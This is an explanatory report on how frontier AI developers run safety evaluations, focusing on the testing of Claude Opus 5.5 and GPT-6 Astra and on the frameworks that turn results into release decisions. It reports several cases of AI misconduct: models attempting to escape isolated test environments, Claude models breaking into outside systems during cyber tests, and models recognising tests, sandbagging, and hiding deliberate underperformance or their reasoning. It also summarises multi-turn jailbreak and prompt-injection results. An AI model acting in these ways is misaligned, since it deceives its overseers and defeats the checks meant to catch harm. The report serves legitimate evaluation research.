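# Safety evaluation teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI: what they test, and what reaches the companies that build on their models

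## What model-level safety evaluation is and who does it

A model-level safety evaluation tests an AI model itself, apart from the product in which people will use it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and other companies that train the most capable general-purpose models employ teams that run these tests on each new model, mostly before release. The teams test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and how hard it is to get past its refusals. Their findings help the company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Some of the findings appear in the system card, a report on the safety tests and their results that the developer publishes with the model. Google and xAI call theirs a model card.

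### Developer, builder and user

Many people use these models through another company's product. Suppose a bank wants an agent on its website that can answer customers' questions and take actions such as blocking a lost card. Training its own model would cost far more than the bank could justify, so it pays to use a developer's model. The bank's software sends each customer's message to the model through an API, the interface for such requests, and gets back a reply or an action to carry out. The bank writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to account records and decides what it may do without a human. The customer may never learn whose model is answering.

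The bank in this example is a builder, a company that makes its own product or agent on another company's model. (The law calls it a downstream provider.) It sits between the model's developer and the user. Safety evaluators can test the model alone, with any refusal behavior it learned in training. They can also test the model as the developer serves it, with system-level safeguards such as classifiers that scan requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Or they can test the bank's finished agent, with the bank's instructions, records and permissions.

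A good result for one of these objects may not hold for the next. A model that reliably refuses to write a scam email could still follow a prompt injection when acting as the bank's agent. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page, file or message to redirect an agent that reads it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI can fail, makes the general point that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that surround it in real use.

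The bank can test its own agent, as sensible banks do. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) illustrates what such a company checks. The tests cover whether the agent makes up facts, follows procedure, takes the correct action, and notices when data are missing or in conflict. A second language model plays the customer, because a recorded conversation stops making sense as soon as the agent asks something the original agent didn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that builders run tests like these, because teams without them discover faults only once the product is live. None of the checks in the business-agent paper covers viruses or sabotage, and a bank has no virologists, so it depends on the developer for that knowledge.

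### Four fields of work

Developers' safety testing falls roughly into four fields. Misuse covers people using a model to cause harm, from romance scams to malware. Deception and other misaligned behaviour covers what the model does against its deployers' intentions, such as lying about its work or reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended). Cybersecurity covers the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its own resistance to attack. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The usual examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the automation of AI research, which might advance capabilities faster than anyone could oversee them.

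Dangerous capabilities, misuse and misaligned behaviour overlap, so one test result may matter to three teams. For example, a model's skill at hacking is a dangerous capability. It becomes a misuse problem when a criminal uses it, and a misaligned behaviour problem when an agent breaks into a machine that nobody asked it to touch.

Deception can also spoil measurements in the other fields. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic found that its models, in some scenarios, recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Anthropic worries that an aware model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, either on a person's instructions or of its own accord. A low score on a weapons test is therefore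 reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Testers can look for hints in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, but Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and may miss cases.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether protections hold

Testers test a model for three quite different things, and a reader of a system card needs to know which one a given number measures.

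The oldest question in safety evaluation is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". One test of capability is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, gives a human expert baseline of 22% on this test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, give or take about eight points, and the coding model scored close to the expert baseline. Such scores are evidence of knowledge, but they don't show whether a model would share that knowledge with a stranger or whether the stranger could use it in a laboratory.

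Because the definition covers what a model could do "if it tried", testers often put capability questions to a helpful-only model, a version with reduced refusal training. An ordinary model may decline a question about growing a pathogen, and the test would then record the refusal as a lack of ability. Someone may later get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and train the refusals away. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It quotes OpenAI as aiming to test with a negligible rate of refusals, the highest settings and the best available supporting software, and as treating even that result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.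 Testing this way also carries a risk, because a model running without its usual safeguards may probe beyond the environment built to contain it, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Builders can easily misread a helpful-only score. It describes something close to the worst case, and it comes from a version of the model that the bank will never receive.

Evaluators need to measure what a model tends to do separately from what it can do, because two equally skilled models can behave differently. These tendencies are called propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates one with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a model that can do the arithmetic may still take the certain $10 because it is averse to risk. The paper found that differences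 in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar ability.

Safety teams also care about more harmful tendencies, such as sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test set in a simulated AI company. The government institute gives the model safety research of the kind that developers now hand to their own models, and looks for signs that it undermines the work. Nearly any capable model could spoil an experiment, so the test looks at whether this one does when it has the opportunity. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, does the most damage to this kind of test, because the results are useful only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere.

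In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave to find weaknesses in its protections. Researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, attacked 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that unfolded over a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). By Cisco's figures, single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.74% of cases and the longer attacks in 24.68%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. Developers have since released newer models, so the comparison between models is dated, but the gap between the two methods is a reason to be wary of published refusal scores based on single prompts.

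In the Cisco study, longer attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. This matters to builders because they may leave reasoning off to save time or money. The researchers found no mention of this kind of difference on any model card they reviewed.

Refusing more often doesn't solve the problem either. In research that Business Standard described in November 2026, Anthropic argued that a model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on refusals but fail a person in crisis. Anthropic therefore wants testers to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and to fail a model if it responds badly at any point in a simulated conversation. The bank would have reason to agree, since a help agent that won't discuss fraud is no use to a customer who has just been defrauded.

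### From a test result to a release

These numbers alone are not enough to decide whether a company should release a model. To help make that decision, developers have written safety frameworks, which are published policies that say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies measures it chose in advance if a model crosses a given line.

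A company starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. One example is a person with basic scientific training who wants to produce a known pathogen but lacks the know-how. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it must add protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables such a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI's baseline for that comparison is the tools available in 2021.

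Testers can't ethically check whether a novice with a chatbot would produce a pathogen, so they use substitutes such as automated tasks, exams like the virology test, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices.

Judging what the results mean is the weakest step in the procedure. A substitute task can show that a model knows a lot without showing where the threshold lies, and a clean result does not prove safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies in 2025 could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they added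 protections as if it had. By contrast, the post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains that the scores companies publish often look strong, and that companies seldom explain why those scores indicate safety.

If the company judges that the model has reached the threshold, or may have, it applies safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, tighter security around the weights, and sometimes trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities refused to everyone else. Before release, testers attack the model with its safeguards in place, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. If they aren't, most frameworks provide for holding the model back. The company makes this decision itself, and Bengio and colleagues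 found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate it before release.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine common elements.

| Element | What the company undertakes to do | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Guard the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limit misuse of the released model | 12 |
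| Conditions for halting deployment | Withhold a model whose protections fall short | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building it further in such a case | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Test so as not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Fix when tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Arrange internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Revise it as knowledge improves | 12 |

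Every company promises mitigations, oversight and future revisions to its policy. Fewer set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to full elicitation, which means testing the model at its full capability. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities can miss that the model has crossed a threshold. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) contained all nine elements. xAI's lacked three: conditions for halting development, full elicitation and a schedule for evaluations.

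The count also combines thresholds that measure different things. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns what the model can do. xAI's criterion for release was that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which tests its protections. A very knowledgeable model could meet xAI's criterion by refusing such questions, but a jailbreak could still get it to answer them.

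METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with a more flexible version 3.0. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as a plan of action and no longer as a set of commitments. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with fuller frameworks, but notes that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides.

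These policies mention builders mostly as a possible channel for misuse. Microsoft's is a partial exception because it covers the sort of information the bank would need. METR quotes a safeguard that commits Microsoft to documenting a model's capabilities and limitations, including factors that affect safe use, and to adjusting customer documentation when problems emerge.

### Who does the testing

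Several kinds of specialist share the work. Capability testers, including biologists, security engineers and machine-learning staff, build the exams and trials and try to get the best performance out of the model. Alignment researchers look for deception and sabotage. In a typical method that Anthropic describes, they imagine a setting where an agent could do harm, write it up as a simulated deployment and watch what the model does. Misuse and enforcement staff write the rules for users, advise on training, test for harmful answers and act against abuse after release, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes. Outside contractors supply expertise and sometimes the tests themselves. The security firm Irregular, for example, built cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic ran on its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details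 models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026). METR keeps more distance from developers, accepting access to their models but no payment for its risk assessments. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often work with restricted access to the model, little information about it and not much time.

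## How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September 2026, through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model came out the same day, so most builders could read about the safety tests as soon as they could use the model. A few had used it before then. Clio, a legal-software company, had left the model working on its code overnight, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

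Anthropic states many of its findings by comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, its July predecessor, or with Claude Mythos 5.1, a very capable model that Anthropic withholds from general release. So how worried a reader should be depends partly on what Anthropic had concluded about those older models.

### The teams and their documents

The Frontier Red Team looks for the upper limit of what a model can do, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. According to Anthropic's research pages, the Alignment team studies the risks of models and how to keep future ones honest and harmless, and the Interpretability team studies how models work inside. Safeguards staff work to prevent dangerous use, and a Threat Intelligence team investigates people who have abused the models.

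Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), links test results to the decision to release a model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi summarised the procedure for a model from February 2026. One team tested for specific capabilities, an Alignment Stress-Testing team criticised its findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the result. Outside testers contributed, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. The outside testers for Opus 5.5 included METR and Frontier Design, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

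A system card covers one release. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers from its models more broadly. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic reuses some earlier assessments when it releases a new model. When it released Opus 4.8 earlier in the year, it wrote no new Risk Report and skipped some manual tests because it had already assessed Mythos, a stronger model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi found this reasonable but warned that a company could withhold a model as too dangerous and then cite that model as the reason the next one needs no extra precautions. However, thezvi doubted that this had happened with Opus 4.8. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the alignment risk rating it had published in August, more than five weeks before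 the release.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The RSP's two thresholds in this field are CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals and deadlines, describes both dangers. With known weapons, Anthropic worries that people with a basic technical background could cause catastrophic damage. With novel weapons, it worries that better-equipped groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

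Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its results on the chemical and biological tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

The emphasis on scarce experts comes from a policy change. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons. Under version 3.3 of the RSP, it asks whether the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. thezvi objected that this threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card but a revision in the policy itself.

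The disagreement is about what stops people from making a new pathogen. If the decisive obstacle is the lack of a top virologist, Anthropic is measuring the right thing. But thezvi thinks many smaller barriers together stop them. In that case, a model could help a team past most of those barriers without replacing the virologist, and Anthropic would still place it below CB-2.

Because Opus 5.5 meets CB-1, Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, its most capable publicly available models. Help Net Security reports that organisations can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program if these safeguards interfere with their legitimate research.

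Anthropic tests its biological-weapons classifiers partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had compared these bounties with an automated red-teaming system. The comparison used eight questions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, each tested on three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

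Eight questions is a small sample, and Anthropic announced the result before publishing a detailed account of how it scored the attacks. The result shows that a program found better attacks than the paid humans did, but not how well the classifiers resisted the attacks. Anthropic can now test a new classifier in two days, though a similar program would be equally useful to an attacker.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on 133 million chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company revised its rating for known weapons for the worse after the fact. Better jailbreak tests would not have found the gap, because there were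 no classifiers running on those chats to attack.

### Speeding up AI research

Anthropic also checks whether a model could take over the research that produces its successors. Its threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5's research skills were equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1's, but that the model was still far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling, and it says the results of outside tests were consistent with this.

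*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of research skill have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to show further progress. Measuring the company's pace therefore makes sense, but it gives poor early warning, because a speed-up can be recorded only once it has happened and has to last before anyone can call it sustained.

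There may also be little time to notice. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

### Hacking

Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. This is a big step for a general-purpose model. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber work. It had also reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its tests, which included ExploitBench, ExploitGym and one built around Firefox 147. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

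Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos models but sells Opus 5.5 widely, so it relies heavily on the classifiers around Opus 5.5. It has set them to block more requests than it would like, which it describes as a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives (harmless requests that the classifiers block). Its testers found no jailbreak of critical severity.

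Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A security company that pays for Opus 5.5 will therefore often get answers from Opus 4.8, and the Opus 5.5 test results don't apply to those answers. This could matter because thezvi noticed some regression on prompt injection in the Opus 4.8 card. Vulnerability to prompt injection is a serious weakness in an agent that reads suspicious files.

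### Harmful requests, influence campaigns and agents

Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on ordinary misuse, but reports several regressions. When testers sent a single harmful request, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless answer slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance, and on influence operations. It rarely refused harmless requests.

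Anthropic also tested the model as an agent, in its programming tool Claude Code and in settings where the model operates a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Both findings may well have the same cause, since a model readier to help a security professional is probably readier to help someone posing as one. Either way, builders shouldn't rely on the model alone to turn malicious users away.

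The influence-campaign test measures how effectively a model can plan and run a covert operation, so Anthropic runs it on a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, describes the set-up, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets the tools of a simulated social media platform and has to run a campaign from start to finish despite simulated moderation and hostile responses. One of the two scenarios is a voter-suppression campaign disguised as a grassroots movement. The helpful-only Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

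Opus 5.5 is better than its predecessor at running an influence operation when it doesn't refuse. In the long conversations about influence operations, the version with full safety training also responded less safely than its predecessor. Neither change is dramatic, but both are worse for safety.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 in every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. But Anthropic says that in at least some settings the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. The bank from the previous section, whose agent reads messages from strangers, would want to know which settings those are.

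Builders can adjust Opus 5.5's reasoning effort but can't turn reasoning off, so the weakness Cisco found in Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't arise.

### How wide misuse has become

Two weeks before the release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which examined whether models could find people from scraps of information and write guidance software for attack drones. The team tested Opus 5 and earlier Mythos models, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, and open models from China.

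In one test, the models guessed the locations of 6,000 social media photos, with no search tools and no location data in the files. The team scored each guess by its distance from the true location. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 181 km for Opus 5 and 384 km for Sonnet 5. Champion players of GeoGuessr, a game about guessing locations from Street View images, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

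Another test gave the models a week of each user's tweets from an old public dataset and asked them to work out where the user lived. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre of their home. Most of those users had named a dormitory, street or venue, but 17 had given themselves away through clues such as slang, bus lines and local sports teams. To check whether the models were just remembering the dataset, the team gave them the users' pseudonyms without any posts. No model did better than it would have by always guessing New York.

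Most people are protected from this sort of tracking because it takes so much of an analyst's time. In a test on linking one person's accounts across several platforms, a human would need about two and a half hours just to read the typical bundle of posts. Mythos Preview delivered its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were synthetic and somewhat unnatural, so the team uses the scores to compare models, not to predict real performance.

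In the drone test, the model wrote flight code for a simulated quadcopter chasing a vehicle on a road. The drone started 300 to 450 metres away with a camera, motion sensors and a barometer, but no GPS. After each launch, the model received the flight data and could revise its code. It had twelve launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches. Its score was the share of launches that hit the target.

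| Model | Parked, bright vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. The tests were also simulated, so they did not cover building such weapons, which requires materials and a workshop.

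Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 hit the target twice as often as Mythos 5. A model can be much stronger at something dangerous without being stronger overall, which is a reason for care whenever Anthropic judges a new model by comparing it with an old one.

Besides testing what a model could do for a criminal, Anthropic has studied what criminals actually do with it. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of them (560) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking in, but use was shifting towards this later,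 harder stage. The share of accounts that Anthropic's scoring system rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose methods it could reconstruct in detail, and Anthropic assigned the risk scores itself. Some of the rise might come from better detection. The study is more persuasive in showing that the usual signs of a skilled attacker no longer work. The least skilled people used about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20, because the model supplied the know-how. Risk also didn't depend on whether someone used a chat window, Claude Code or the API. The most dangerous people stood out because they had built software around the model that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input.

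Anthropic used the findings to design its cyber safeguards, and it has also introduced classifiers against surveillance and weapons work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) now describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. This definition is broader than the one in the biology threshold, which concerns whether a person could make the weapon at all.

### Deception and other misaligned behaviour

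Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit of the model's behaviour in roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

Opus 5.5 made about 85% fewer attempts than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to get around assigned limits, such as by breaking out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic rated all of Opus 5.5's attempts as low in severity and said the model had reported each one itself, according to Help Net Security. A builder that runs a million tasks a month cares about how many attempts remain, which depends on how often the older models tried.

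Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good test of honesty because the model must either admit failure or fake success. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of the real incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests.

Anthropic says there are signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Exame, *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1*, 2026). Some of the 85% improvement could therefore come from the model being better at spotting tests, and the published comparison can't separate that from a real change in behaviour.

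Researchers can check alignment tests by deliberately training models with known faults, called model organisms, and seeing whether the tests detect those faults. Anthropic has published such work in its Risk Reports, but in October it acknowledged that it had done less than it intended. It also retired the roadmap goal that covered this work while it reconsiders its alignment goals.

### The August Risk Report and what the public doesn't see

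In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that would show up across all settings. It also argues that its monitoring and other controls would probably stop a catastrophe even if some of these claims were wrong.

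In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cyber tests. Three weeks earlier, in the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic had still cited its "very low" rating for Fable 5 and said that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

Builders may also have to rely on an incomplete report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic removed five passages from that report before publishing it. METR saw those passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In August, Anthropic said the scope of redactions was one of the parts of its policy that had changed since February.

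Anthropic's reasons for cutting text have been fairly consistent. In a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it said it had removed material that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify publishing it. Technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full report. The uncut roadmap goes to full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic doesn't list customers among the readers of either full document.

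Both reasons are sensible, but readers have to trust Anthropic, because they can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, was moderately reassured by how much bad news Anthropic had volunteered, on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

### Anthropic's own complaints about safety tests

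In its November 2026 research on safety tests, Anthropic criticised the reliance on refusal rates, along with many other problems. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," it wrote, in a passage that Ryan quotes. Scores can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Single-prompt tests miss failures that appear when a user escalates gradually, as when a model handles the first message well but fails by the fifth. Many tests also lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Developers often have an AI model grade the answers, and Anthropic says they should check those grades against the judgment of human experts.

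Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers refusals and single prompts well. Anthropic counted needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also tested whole conversations, which was useful because the setbacks on surveillance and influence operations appeared in the long ones. Anthropic indicated some uncertainty too, for instance by noting that a small drop in the election-integrity results was within the margin of error.

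Construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, is harder to establish. The influence-campaign test is a good attempt, since the model has to get a campaign past moderators, not just write a persuasive post. The alignment audit's validity is more doubtful. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of the card for an earlier model, praised Anthropic's candour but found some verdicts more confident than the methods justified. It argued that testers who read the chain of thought miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness.

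Anthropic has since been open about awareness in Opus 5.5. It also partly addresses reasoning that the model doesn't write out, because interpretability researchers examine the model's internal workings as well as its words. Anthropic says all its recent cards include interpretability evidence.

The critique's remaining complaint was that the graders came largely from the same family as the model they graded, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic extended the practice in August, when it included Claude's review of the misalignment argument in the Risk Report. A model can be a useful reviewer, but it may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. Comparing the graders with human experts, as Anthropic itself advises, would help if Anthropic also published how often the two disagree.

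## How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, makes most of its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model from July. OpenAI had treated Sol as High, one level below Critical, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

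In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its limits and reported honestly on its work far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at controlling what its chain of thought revealed, and it could hide deliberate underperformance when testers told it to. These abilities make its good results harder to interpret than the same results from an older model.

### The Preparedness team and its framework

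The Preparedness team, part of OpenAI's Safety Systems group, tests models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It had no dedicated head for much of 2025. OpenAI advertised the job that December and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The advisory group also sees a full report on the safeguards, but OpenAI publishes only a summary because it thinks some of the details would help attackers.

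OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can help novices create known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The 2025 version set the High threshold for AI self-improvement at roughly the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

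OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

### The Critical threshold for hacking

A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity and turn them into working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Hardened systems have extra defences against attack. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

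OpenAI began with automated benchmarks. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and earns credit for each verified step towards running its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra's training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different known flaw.

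OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September. Some of the drop from 100% may come from stricter scoring, since ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 challenges that gives no partial credit. The table compares this and other cyber results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Irregular ran the last two tests.

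| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer programs without source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
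| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

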